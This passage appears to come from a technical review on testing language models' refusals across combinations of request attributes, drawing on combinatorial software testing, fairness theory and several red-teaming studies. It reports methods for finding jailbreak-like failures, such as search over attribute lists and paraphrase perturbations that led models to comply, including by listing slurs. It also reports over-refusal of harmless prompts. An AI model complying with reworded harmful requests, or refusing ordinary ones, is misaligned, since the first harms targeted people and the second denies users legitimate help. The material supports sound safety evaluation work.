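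The researchers also fitted the kind of sum the theorem describes to the networks' responses. For convolutional networks on the context task, the sum generally explained more than 95% of the variance, though it explained less when the digits were close together. This is strong evidence that deep networks can behave additively on new combinations. But both tasks have additive solutions, so the sum would also fit well to a network that had learned the correct rule.

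The numerical predictions were less successful. The theory assumes that internal representations stay fixed during training, but those of the convolutional networks changed substantially. Simpler, fully connected networks added perfectly when the test values fell within the range of the training values, although the theory predicts some shrinkage there too. Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test language models but name this as a possible next step.

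### When models learn new features

The most obvious difference between language models and kernel models is that training changes a language model's internal features. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's experiments, learning features allowed a network to overcome the additive limit. The task was to work out which items are equivalent, given that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. This task has the same structure as exclusive-or, so kernel models fail on new pairs. An ordinary network solved it when the researchers started it with small weights, which encourage feature learning. Its internal units had come to respond identically to equivalent items.

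A language model could do something similar with attributes. If it has learned to treat nurses and pharmacists alike, it may apply what it learned about nurses asking dosage questions to pharmacists asking them. The prediction *f*(A) + *f*(B) − *f*(neither) would then be wrong, even if training never included a pharmacist asking about dosage.

Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, measured how much feature learning can help by comparing ordinary networks with the neural tangent kernel, the kernel model that describes an extremely wide network whose weights barely move in training. One test used sparse parity, an extension of exclusive-or in which the answer depends on whether the sum of a few of the many inputs is odd or even. An ordinary two-layer network's error was 10,000 to 1,000,000 times smaller than the kernel's. The kernel did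 as well as ordinary networks or better on smooth functions.

They also proved that the gap can grow exponentially with depth. Their example is a sawtooth curve that a network builds by repeatedly folding a line, so that each layer doubles the number of peaks. The number of examples the kernel needs grows at least as fast as 4ᴸ for *L* layers, while the number the best possible method needs grows only polynomially. In practice, gradient descent often fails to learn this curve, so the proof does not show that real networks would learn it. The results concern how much data a learner needs, and do not show that networks can judge pairs of attributes that were missing from training.

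### Fine-tuning as a kernel model

Safety training usually starts from a model that has already learned its features from a vast amount of text. If further training barely changes the weights, kernel theory might still describe what that training adds. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, studied when this holds. Their approximation is

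*f*(*x*) ≈ *f*₀(*x*) + ∇*f*₀(*x*) · (θ − θ₀)

Here *f*₀ is the model before fine-tuning, and θ₀ and θ are the weights before and after. The gradient ∇*f*₀(*x*) measures how a small change in each weight affects the output for input *x*. The last term is a kernel model, in which two inputs are similar if the same weight changes affect both.

This approximation does not always hold during fine-tuning. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original weights and proved a limit on how far the fine-tuned model can drift from its kernel version. The limit loosens as training continues, and too strong a penalty can make the model worse at its new task. Developers of commercial models rarely publish enough detail about safety training for outsiders to check whether the approximation applies.

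Even where the theory applies, the additive rule does not necessarily follow. The term *f*₀(*x*) can contain any interaction that the model learned in its original training. The similarities between requests also come from that training, so they may depend on more than the number of shared attributes. For example, the model might represent a photograph of a rooftop with a remark about falling as similar to an explicit mention of suicide, even though the explicit request contains neither the photograph nor the remark. A model trained to refuse the explicit request could then also refuse the pair.

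### Recognising parts and judging the whole

Several recent theories of compositional generalization concern whether a model can recognise familiar attributes in a new combination. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, considered a training set similar to a set of single-attribute tests. It contains a starting example and, for each attribute, one example that differs from the starting example only in that attribute. For ten yes-or-no attributes, it covers 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations.

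They proved that simple linear classifiers trained on any such set can recognise every attribute in all the other combinations and give consistent probabilities only if the model's representation is a sum of one part per attribute and changes in different attributes are perpendicular. Real image models only partly meet these conditions. Such sums explained about 40% to 60% of the variation in their representations, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Models that came closer to meeting the conditions were also better at recognising attributes in new combinations.

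This ideal has a drawback for refusals, because a linear read-out of such a representation can only add up each attribute's separate effect. A model could therefore represent the rooftop and the remark perfectly and still need a non-linear step to classify the combination as dangerous.

*Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) also aims to identify unseen combinations of attributes. It assumes that each attribute contributes separately to an "energy", a score that is lower for more likely inputs. Attributes can still have complicated effects on the input. In *Learning by Analogy*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) go beyond additive effects by breaking concepts into simpler ones that a model can recombine in similar contexts. Neither provides a rule for refusal rates, but both show that a model can succeed on new combinations even when the attributes' effects on the input are not additive.

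### Which combinations training covers

Large models learn from so much text that few pairs of common attributes are likely to be new to them. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested whether training on a wide range of combinations is enough for networks to handle unseen ones. They built artificial tasks by combining modules, trained standard networks on some combinations and tested them on others. In one experiment with 16 modules, combined up to three at a time, the networks' predictions explained 95% to 100% of the variance on new tasks for all six ways of describing a task to the network. The number of tasks needed in training grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

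Performance depended on which combinations were used in training as well as how many. It fell when some modules were rare, or when one group of modules never occurred with the rest. Safety training would have the second problem if doctors asked only medical questions and lawyers asked only legal ones. A doctor's legal question would then combine two familiar attributes from groups that training had kept apart. Redhardt and colleagues built most of their tasks by summing the modules' weights, so their success may not extend to attributes that interact in less regular ways.

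*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports similar limits for image models. Accuracy dropped by 27% to 95% on unseen combinations. Adding more examples of the same combinations was not enough to prevent this, but more varied training data helped. A developer who wants a model to handle new combinations may therefore gain more from adding new pairings to the training data than from adding more examples of old ones.

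### Answering directly or step by step

Some combinations are only superficially new, because they have the same overall effect as a combination seen in training. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small language-model-style networks to apply sequences of operations to strings of letters, such as sorting the letters and then keeping only the vowels. Networks that gave only a final answer were right about 80% of the time when every test sequence had at least approximately the same effect as a training sequence, but their accuracy was close to zero when none did.

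Llama-3-8B showed a similar pattern when predicting the output of computer programs. Fine-tuning helped substantially when the test programs performed the same task as programs in the training data, but very little otherwise.

Tests of refusals could mislead for the same reason. If a model has learned to refuse a drug question in English, the same question in Hindi is a new combination but requires the same decision. A harmless photograph and a harmless remark that together suggest suicide require a different decision from the one each would get alone. A test set consisting mostly of combinations like the Hindi question would overestimate how well the model handles combinations like the photograph and remark.

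Networks did much better when Pruthi and colleagues trained them to write out the result of each operation. They were nearly perfect on new sequences of the same length as those in training, even when the overall effect was new. Their accuracy fell when operations appeared in positions that had been rare in training, so networks that worked step by step still needed enough training examples of operations in those positions.

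Reasoning could help a chatbot in the same way. If it first writes that the photograph and the remark together suggest a risk of suicide, it has turned an unfamiliar pair into a single familiar attribute, and even a purely additive decision could then be correct. But the networks in the experiment learned from correct intermediate results for every step, and a chatbot's safety training may not include correct reasoning about each combination.

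The earlier results on inferred aims suggest that reasoning also helps only if the model judges its own conclusion. Fu and colleagues found that a protective system prompt improved safety in those tests but did not close the gap between stated and inferred aims.

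## Testing combinations without testing all of them

Developers rarely publish which combinations their safety training covered, so an evaluator usually has to find a model's mistakes by testing it. Software engineers also face more combinations than they can test. A program with 20 settings and ten values for each has 10²⁰ configurations. In combinatorial testing, engineers cover every small group of values, such as every pair, and leave almost all complete configurations untested.

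The method works if most failures depend on only a few values. Suppose a faulty line of code runs only when the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300. Any test that meets both conditions triggers the failure, whatever the other settings are, so a set of tests that covers every pair of values will find it.

### How many parameters a software failure involves

Most of the evidence comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which began studying the question in 1999. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) collects the early results. In 109 recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of settings would have exposed 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw involved four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, more than 70% of failures involved only one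 or two conditions, and none involved more than six. For the web server, Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) attributed roughly 40% of failures to a single value and another 30% to a combination of two.

The 2004 paper also added 329 error reports from a large NASA system for scientific data. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) report in *Practical Combinatorial Testing* that a single value triggered 67% of the NASA failures. Combinations of up to two values accounted for 93%, and combinations of up to three for 98%. They warn that testing only pairs can miss 10% to 40% of a system's bugs, or more.

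Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2016) reported in *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability* that researchers still had not found a failure involving more than six parameters. They also described eight pilot projects in which the defence company Lockheed Martin cut testing costs by about 20%. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the pattern the "interaction rule" but adds that covering small groups of parameters does not guarantee finding every defect.

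The data probably overrepresent failures with few causes. The medical study could use only 109 of 342 recalls because the other reports had too little detail to count the conditions, and a failure with many causes is harder to diagnose. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* describes the evidence as "certainly not conclusive", and one of the studies it lists used errors that researchers had planted.

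### Covering arrays

A covering array is a set of tests in which every combination of any *t* attribute values appears at least once. With *t* = 2, it covers every pair. Here is a covering array for three attributes with two values each:

| Prompt | Topic | Language | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gardening | English | None |
| 2 | Gardening | Hindi | Nurse |
| 3 | Drugs | English | Nurse |
| 4 | Drugs | Hindi | None |

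These four prompts contain all 12 pairs of values, but only half of the eight possible combinations. None of them has a nurse asking about a drug in Hindi, so the tests would not reveal a failure that occurs only with that combination.

The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of attributes. In an example that NASA published, 13 tests cover all 960 groups of three values for ten yes-or-no parameters, while testing every configuration would take 1,024 tests.

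Ten attributes with four values each make 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. But there are 45 ways to choose two attributes and 16 pairs of values for each choice, which makes only 720 pairs of values. Each prompt has a value for every attribute, so it covers 45 of these pairs. The evaluator therefore needs at least 720 / 45 = 16 prompts to cover them all.

Sixteen prompts are not enough here, because they could cover every pair of values only if no pair occurred twice. Each value would have to appear in exactly four prompts, so any given prompt would share each of its ten values with three others. That makes 30 matches among the 15 other prompts, so at least one of them would match the given prompt on at least two values, and that pair would occur twice. In their 2004 paper, Kuhn and colleagues estimate that real arrays can take two to three times the theoretical minimum. For parameters with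 ten values each, the minimum for pairs is 100 tests, and one tool needed 180.

### Repeating the tests

Ordinary software often fails every time the triggering values occur, so one test per pair can be enough. A language model can respond differently to the same prompt each time, so one good response is weak evidence that the model won't fail on that pair, either by giving a harmful answer or by over-refusing.

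If a model fails 1% of the time, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. One failure would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

Giving each of the 720 pairs 300 trials takes 216,000 trials. Each prompt provides one trial for 45 pairs, so the minimum rises from 16 to 4,800 prompts. The same calculation for larger groups gives:

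| Size of group | Groups of values | Groups in one prompt | Minimum prompts | Minimum with 300 trials per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 45 | 16 | 4,800 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 120 | 64 | 19,200 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 210 | 256 | 76,800 |
| 6 | 860,160 | 210 | 4,096 | 1,228,800 |

Covering groups of six, the largest number in NIST's data, with 300 trials each would take more prompts than testing every combination once.

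The 1% limit applies to a pair's failure rate averaged over everything else that varied in its 300 trials, which were the other eight attributes, the wording and the randomness of the model's responses. The other attributes have 65,536 possible settings, and 300 trials cover less than 0.5% of them. Suppose the model fails whenever the pair occurs with particular values of four other attributes, and never otherwise. Those four values occur together in one setting out of 256, so the pair's average failure rate is about 0.4%, which is below the limit. If the evaluator sets the other attributes at random, there is a 31% chance that all 300 trials will miss the problem.

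The 95% confidence also applies to each pair separately. If every pair had a true failure rate of 1%, about 35 of the 720 would still show no failures. To be 95% confident about all the pairs at once, an evaluator could run about 950 trials per pair, which raises the minimum to about 15,200 prompts.

Grading errors also accumulate across trials. With 300 trials per pair, a grader that wrongly flags 1% of good responses would report at least one failure in about 95% of pairs.

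### Covering categories, styles and persuasion

*ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) applied combinatorial coverage to safety tests of language models. Its tool combines 14 categories of harm with six writing styles, such as slang and role-play, and five persuasion techniques, such as citing an expert. GPT-3.5 wrote three prompts for each of the 420 combinations, 1,260 in total. The tool can also cover every pair of options rather than every three-way combination, which would take at least 84 combinations (14 × 6).

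The researchers sent each prompt once to each of seven older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. The version of the tool that found the most failures produced 8,820 responses, of which GPT-3.5 judged 1,126 (13%) unsafe. For five of the seven models, at least two of the tool's three versions found more than twice as many unsafe responses as the same number of prompts from an existing dataset did.

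This does not show that covering combinations helped. The tool wrote its prompts using examples that had already led GPT-3.5 to respond unsafely, and all three versions covered the same 420 combinations. The prompts also don't always fit the harmful purpose of their category. One published sample asks how communities can prevent cruelty to animals, which a model should answer.

Role-play and technical language produced the most unsafe responses overall, while the persuasion technique made little difference. Ugarte and colleagues report these effects one attribute at a time, so their results don't show whether role-play works equally well for every category of harm. Each pair of harm category and style had only 15 prompts, so even if none of them produced a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%. Each complete combination had only three prompts, which raises that limit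 to 63%.

### Coverage inside the model

Another approach measures coverage by a model's activations instead of the features of its prompts. For *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, recorded a model's activations on 100 harmful prompts and found the 64 directions along which they varied most. They treat each direction as a safety concept. The strength of concept *j* in prompt *x* is

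*f*ⱼ(*x*) = *v*ⱼ · (*h*(*x*) − *μ*₀)

where *v*ⱼ is the direction, *h*(*x*) is the prompt's activation and *μ*₀ is the average activation for the 100 prompts. Three of the six coverage measures concern single concepts and three concern compositions. The simplest measure of each kind is:

Safety feature coverage = (number of concepts *j* for which some prompt has *f*ⱼ(*x*) > 5) / 64

Pairwise concept coverage = (number of pairs *i*, *j* for which some prompt has both *f*ᵢ(*x*) > 2.5 and *f*ⱼ(*x*) > 2.5) / 2,016

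Suppose there are only three concepts. If one prompt strongly activates the first two and another activates the third, the tests cover every concept but only one of the three pairs.

The other single-concept measures check whether each concept is ever among the two strongest in a prompt, and how much of its range of strengths the tests cover. The other two compositional measures sort activations into 32 clusters. One counts the clusters the tests reach, and the other counts the clusters with at least one test far from the centre.

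Wei and colleagues compared sets of 100 harmful prompts that covered two, five or ten categories of harm. Going from two categories to ten raised *RACC*'s single-concept measures by an average of 33% and its compositional measures by 72%. Older measures based on individual neurons rose by 1%. In another test, adding harmless prompts raised the neuron-based measures by 22% and *RACC*'s measures by less than 1%.

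Compositional coverage had little advantage over single-concept coverage for choosing effective attacks. Wei and colleagues ranked batches of prompts by how much coverage they added. The top half contained an average of 115 successful attacks with the compositional measures, 114 with the single-concept measures and 89 with the neuron-based ones.

Pairwise coverage can also reach its maximum too early. On one benchmark, the basic test set reached coverage of 0.45 for Vicuna-7B and 0.48 for Llama 2 7B, but 1.00 for Qwen2.5-7B, so further tests could not raise Qwen's coverage. The fixed threshold of 2.5 was evidently too low for that model. Wei and colleagues also propose thresholds that adapt to each model.

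Even with well-chosen thresholds, coverage is hard to interpret. The 64 directions come from a statistical procedure and may not match attributes such as language or persona. They can also miss the dormant features that Prakash and colleagues found. High coverage means that the tests produced varied activations, whether or not the model responded correctly.

### Searching for failures

Covering arrays spread tests evenly, whereas search-based testing uses earlier results to choose the next tests. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues extended their earlier method, *STELLAR* (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026). Each test is a list of feature values, such as a category of harm, a degree of politeness and a type of spelling error. One language model turns the list into a prompt, and another scores the safety of the response. The algorithm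 favours lists that lead to unsafe responses, swaps values between them, changes some values at random and tests the new lists.

The researchers gave each method two hours per model and averaged the number of failures over six runs:

| Model | Search | Search that also rewards variety | Coverage of groups of four | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91 | 49 | 27 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 216 | 114 | 79 | 77 |
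| gpt-oss-120b | 155 | 39 | 21 | 21 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 99 | 59 | 56 | 51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 269 | 209 | 121 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 412 | 251 | 194 | 198 |

For most models, covering groups of four values did little better than choosing prompts at random. One likely reason is that a large random sample covers most small groups anyway. One of these runs used about 900 tests, and in the example with ten attributes, 900 random prompts would include about 97% of all groups of four values.

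The coverage method did better on an open-source assistant that controls a car's windows, lights and seat heating. It found an average of 61 failures with GPT-4o, compared with 19 for random choice. A car's settings resemble ordinary software parameters, which may explain the advantage. But on an industrial version of the assistant, random choice found more failures with GPT-4o, 281 compared with 232.

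Search finds many failures, but the share of its tests that fail is not an estimate of a model's ordinary failure rate, because the algorithm keeps returning to prompts similar to those that already caused failures. The failures it finds are also less varied than those found by random choice. In the safety tests, Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures and compared samples of equal size. Plain search found failures in 50% of the groups, the version that rewards variety in 58%, and random choice in 65%. All these figures depend on an imperfect judge, GPT-4o mini, and on prompts that may not have the intended features.

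### From refusal to compliance

In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) started with 56 safety claims about self-harm, violence and bias that they found in the developers' system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Outsiders could test 29 of the claims with prompts, and an existing benchmark had suitable prompts for only 17 of those.

The researchers then took 97 harmful prompts from the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94 and GPT-5.5 refused 93. A program altered the prompts by replacing words with synonyms, adding or removing modifiers, paraphrasing, switching between first and third person, or substituting another identity group. Both models received 1,836 altered prompts.

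Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each responded to altered versions of the prompts it had refused. Automated judges flagged 312 of the 3,417 responses (9%) as compliance, but human reviewers confirmed only 19 (0.6% of all responses) as real compliance with a request that was still harmful. These 19 came from 11 of the 167 pairs of a model and an original prompt it had refused (6.6%). This rate was similar for the two models, at 7.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.0% for GPT-5.5. The true rates may be higher, because people reviewed only the flagged responses.

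In half of the 312 flagged cases, the alteration had removed the harmful intent, but 89% of a broader sample of 150 altered prompts had kept it. Faulty tests are common among apparent failures because a model should answer a request that is no longer harmful. Any tool that generates prompts from a list of attributes can have the same problem.

When Moshood and colleagues sent the flagged prompts again, about 80% of the responses still counted as compliance. This figure covers all 312 cases and relies on the automated judges, so it doesn't show how consistently the models complied in the 19 confirmed cases.

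The study did not isolate the effect of each change either, because the program could apply several in a row. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 refused a request for slurs that the user could use against Black people, but listed slurs in all five runs when the altered prompt named Asian Americans and asked what slurs "will be used". Either change alone could have caused the difference, or it could have required both. A factorial design could distinguish these explanations.

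### No known limit for language models

The structure of program code may explain why software failures involve so few parameters. A 2019 tutorial from SBA Research, an Austrian research centre, examines 7,685 conditions in aircraft software. The number of variables per condition is distributed much like the number of parameters involved in failures. A model's refusals do not come from conditions that programmers wrote, so this explanation gives no reason to expect that refusals also depend on only a few attributes.

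Software parameters are also finite, and engineers can look them up. Nobody can list every attribute of a request in ordinary language, which may include its tone, spelling, implied purpose and what the user said ten messages earlier. A covering array therefore covers only the attributes the tester chose.

Choosing the values is just as difficult. When a software parameter has too many values, engineers divide them into classes and test one value from each, assuming the others in the class behave the same way. That assumption would have failed for stated identities in the persona study described earlier, because refusals differed widely between personas. Kuhn and colleagues also cautioned in 2004 that combinatorial testing may work less well when failures depend on a sequence of events, as they may in a long conversation.

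The number of attributes in an interaction depends on how the tester describes the request. A tester who lists the photograph of a rooftop and the remark about falling separately would count two attributes. A tester whose list includes "hints at suicide" would count one, and a tester who treats each word as an attribute would count many more. A limit of six would have no clear meaning without an agreed list of attributes.

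Combinatorial testing assumes that most failures involve few factors, as *TestifAI* (2026) notes. No study has established such a limit for language models. According to the same paper, earlier deep learning work used the method to vary tests and did not model how interactions affect behaviour. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) measured the strength of interactions of different sizes in three small language models, but not their effect on refusals.

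The closest evidence concerns ordinary instructions. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models on prompts that set several requirements for one response. With eight requirements, the models met each one 40.7% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. On average, each additional requirement lowered the success rate on every individual requirement by about 8% of its previous value. If refusals follow a similar pattern, the number of attributes could matter as much as which ones are combined, and no small group of attribute values would account for the failures.

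An evaluator who cannot assume a limit on how many attributes interact can add randomly chosen combinations to a covering array. Zero failures in 300 random combinations would put an upper bound of about 1% on the average failure rate over all 1,048,576 combinations, however many attributes interact. The model could still fail every time on 10,000 of those combinations.

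## Whether single-attribute tests can certify combinations

Evaluators could skip most tests of combinations if good results on single attributes guaranteed good results on combinations. A certificate is a guarantee of this kind. It states a limit on how often a model fails and the assumptions behind that limit. The argument for certifying combinations from tests of their parts runs as follows:

1. The model reliably refuses harmful requests with attribute A, and does the same for attribute B.
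2. A known rule connects the refusal rate for a combination to the rates for its attributes, and gives a high rate when theirs are high.
3. Therefore, the model reliably refuses harmful requests with both attributes.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true.

A high refusal rate on plain requests does not show that a model will also refuse altered versions of them. In tests by Moshood and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused nearly all the original prompts, but altered versions produced confirmed counterexamples to six of the nine safety claims for which refusal was the right test. For the other three claims, the researchers found no counterexample, but they do not treat this as verification.

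The argument also does not cover harmful combinations of harmless parts. A model should not refuse a photograph of a rooftop alone, so its refusal rate on such photographs could not certify its response to one paired with a remark about falling.

### What a low failure rate on one attribute guarantees

A low failure rate on A does limit the failure rate on A with B, provided that the tests of A include enough requests with B. Let *F* mean that the model answers a harmful request it should refuse. The failure rate on A is a weighted average:

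P(*F* | A) = P(B | A) × P(*F* | A with B) + P(no B | A) × P(*F* | A without B)

The last product cannot be negative, so leaving it out gives

P(*F* | A with B) ≤ P(*F* | A) / P(B | A)

The failure rate on the combination is therefore at most the failure rate on A divided by the share of A-requests that contain B. If the model refuses 99% of harmful requests with A, the limits are:

| Share of A-requests that contain B | Highest possible failure rate on A with B |
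|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 1% | 100% |

If attribute B appears in 1% of requests with attribute A, a model could fail on every request that has both and still refuse 99% of requests with A. Without further assumptions, that refusal rate can't put a tighter limit on the failure rate for the combination, because all the failures may occur there.

If 1% of requests with attribute A also have attribute B, an evaluator who samples from all A-requests would have to show a failure rate of at most 0.01% to guarantee 99% refusal on the combination. At 95% confidence, that takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. About 300 of those tests would contain B, and 300 failure-free tests of the combination alone would support the same guarantee. Only the larger set, however, covers every attribute that appears in at least 1% of A-requests, including attributes nobody thought to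 list.

Tests in a neutral setting do not provide even this limit. They deliberately leave out B, so the share of tests with B is zero and the formula gives no answer. A model that refuses 99% of neutral requests with A could refuse any proportion of requests with both A and B.

### The same problem in fairness

Researchers who study discrimination by algorithms face the same difficulty. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a population divided equally by race and gender, and a classifier that approves only black men and white women. The classifier approves half of each race and half of each gender, so it looks fair on each attribute, even though it approves every black man and no black woman.

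Their own definition of fairness covers combinations of attributes. It multiplies a group's share of the population by the gap between the group's approval rate and the overall rate, and requires the product to be at most γ. The gap can therefore be as large as γ divided by the group's share, which has the same form as the limit on refusals. If γ is 1%, the gap is limited to 2 percentage points for a group that makes up half the population, but it is not limited at all for a group that makes up 1%.

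Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, object that weighting groups by size leaves very small ones unprotected. They prove that fairness on each attribute limits unfairness on combinations when the attributes are statistically independent, both in the population and among people who receive the same decision. Unfairness on combinations, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' rates, is then at most the sum of the unfairness on each attribute.

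They concede that these conditions almost never hold. For a yes-or-no outcome such as refusal, the conditions allow at most one attribute to affect the outcome, so the theorem cannot certify a combination of two attributes that both affect it. Suppose a model refuses 50% of all requests, 60% of those with attribute A, and 60% of those with attribute B. Under the two conditions, it would have to refuse 0.5 × (0.6/0.5)² = 72% of requests with both attributes and answer 0.5 × (0.4/0.5)² = 32% of them, which is impossible because the two add up to 104%.

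Equal treatment of each group also limits what can happen to combinations less than reliable refusal does. The classifier in Kearns and colleagues' example can be so unfair to combined groups because it approves half of each race and half of each gender. If it approved only 1% of men, it could approve at most 2% of black men, who are half of the men in the example.

### Monotonicity

If adding a harmful attribute never lowers a model's refusal rate, then a model that refuses 99% of requests with attribute A in a neutral context will refuse at least 99% when A is combined with any other harmful attribute. The evaluator does not need to know how common the combination is. Extending this minimum to harmless additions requires the stronger assumption that nothing a user adds lowers the refusal rate.

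Adding even a harmless blank image to a request can change how readily a model refuses it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white picture to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*. They tested 17 open-weight models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. The blank image made the model clearly more inclined to refuse in ten settings and clearly less inclined in seven. One version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 61.8% of the harmful requests without the image and 29.3% with it. Ordinary photographs had much the same effect.

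The stronger assumption is therefore false for several models, and a certificate based on text alone would not hold once a user attached a picture. Even the weaker assumption failed for GPT-5.4 Mini in the protein-design tests, where the model refused less often when the prompt stated a harmful goal.

### A limit on the size of interactions

Software engineers can often assume that a failure depends on only a few settings, but no study has established such a limit for language models. A limit would help less than it might seem. Single-attribute tests are enough only if the limit is one, which means that attributes never interact. If the limit is two, the evaluator has to test every pair but can calculate the results for larger combinations. In log-odds, the prediction for three attributes is

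logit(ABC) = logit(AB) + logit(AC) + logit(BC) − logit(A) − logit(B) − logit(C) + logit(none)

For ten attributes that are each present or absent, 56 tested cells (one neutral, ten with a single attribute and 45 with a pair) would determine all 1,024 combinations. But measurement errors add up. If the log-odds in each tested cell have the same independent error, the prediction has 2.6 times that error for three attributes and about 45 times for all ten. The ten-attribute prediction is therefore useless unless the measurements are extremely precise.

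The audit by Rahul and colleagues gives some evidence of how often pairs of attributes interact, though it measured the traits that models attribute to people, not refusals. Thirteen open models filled in questionnaires about 10,000 invented Indian people, who differed in six identity attributes. On average, only 22 of 738 pairs of identities (3.0%) had a combined effect that differed detectably from the sum of their separate effects. Pairs of a gender identity and a sexual orientation made up less than 2% of all pairs but a third of those that differed.

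This result supports using sums as a first guess, but it cannot rule out interactions in the other 97% of pairs. When the researchers planted interactions of a known size in artificial data, their method found 84% of them. They also had to leave out 47 pairs of caste and economic status because too few of the invented people had both. When they changed those two attributes directly, they found an interaction in 12 of the 13 models. Evaluators who rely on the most common combinations can easily miss such an interaction.

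### A fixed additive score

If each attribute adds a fixed amount to a score, and the model refuses when the score passes a threshold, an evaluator can predict the model's response to any combination from single-attribute tests. Gupta and Tanwisuth's findings give this assumption some support, because system prompts mainly moved the threshold and had less effect on how well models separated safe from unsafe requests.

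The blank-image results allow a more direct check. The evaluator measures how far the image shifts refusals of harmless requests on the *z* scale, then adds the same shift to the text-only refusal rate for harmful requests. For Gemma-3-12B, the image raised refusals of harmless requests from 4.5% to 15.6%, a shift of 0.68. Adding 0.68 to the *z* value of 76.9% gives a predicted refusal rate of 92% for harmful requests with the image. The measured rate was 92.5%. The table gives this calculation for six of the 22 settings:

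| Model | Harmful requests refused, text only | Predicted with blank image | Measured with blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.9% | 92% | 92.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, "Clean" version | 61.8% | 29% | 29.3% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 71.0% | 92% | 89.2% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, reasoning on | 77.1% | 46% | 60.7% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning off | 93.9% | 81% | 69.6% |
| Pixtral-12B | 48.2% | 51% | 23.8% |

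Across all 22 settings, the additive prediction has a median error of about 2 percentage points, compared with 5 for a prediction that assumes the image has no effect. However, the additive prediction is off by more than 10 points in four settings, and for Pixtral-12B it overestimates safety by 27 points. An evaluator could not have known which models would be the exceptions without testing the combination.

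Even if the score were perfectly additive, some combinations could not be certified, because the rule would correctly predict that they miss the standard. For example, suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests sent as text, and adding an image lowers its score by as much as it did for LLaVA. Its refusal rate would fall to 93%, below the 99% standard.

### Sampling from real use

An evaluator can avoid assuming a rule by drawing test requests at random from those that people send. Attributes then occur together as often as they do in use, and the measured failure rate estimates the average rate users will experience. The limit derived earlier also applies, so the results for A provide a guarantee for its common combinations.

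Developers' published tests rarely work this way. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, for example, used deliberately difficult cases. Patterns of use also change after release. If B appears in half of the A-requests during testing but only later starts to appear with a third attribute, the original sample does not test that combination.

### The case for testing parts

Single-attribute tests require relatively few responses. In the earlier example of ten attributes with four values each, an evaluator can test the neutral request and all 30 possible single changes with 31 kinds of request, or 9,300 responses at 300 trials each.

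Single-attribute tests can find failures serious enough to deny a certificate, even though passing them is not enough to grant one. If a model answers a plainly worded harmful request, anyone can get the harmful answer without combining attributes. The average failure rate is also a minimum for the failure rate on the worst combination. If a model fails on 20% of varied requests with attribute A, it must fail at least 20% of the time on some combination that includes A.

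Single-attribute tests may also help evaluators decide what to examine first. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) added further identity attributes to existing fairness tests and gave both versions to ten models. In the results they list for gender and race on two of their four tasks, the models' rankings changed little. The rank correlation between the original and altered tests ranges from 0.84 to 0.99 across eight comparisons, where 1 means an identical order. The researchers conclude, however, that the rankings often became unstable.

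Responses to individual items were much less stable. When the researchers added the word "White" to items about gender, GPT-5-mini's overall score for recognising biased text rose slightly, from 0.653 to 0.700. But the model failed 17% of the items it had previously answered correctly, and correctly answered 32% of those it had previously got wrong.

Averages can also be hard to predict when the parts affect each other, as when one safeguard changes the text that the next one receives. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards with an older model, Vicuna-7B, one at a time and then all together. The separate results implied that the full system would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%.

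### Average users and determined attackers

A prediction that is right on average may be enough for ordinary use, but an attacker looks for the combination the model handles worst. If requests are spread evenly over 100 combinations and the model fails on 1% of requests, all the failures could come from one combination, and an attacker who finds it would succeed every time.

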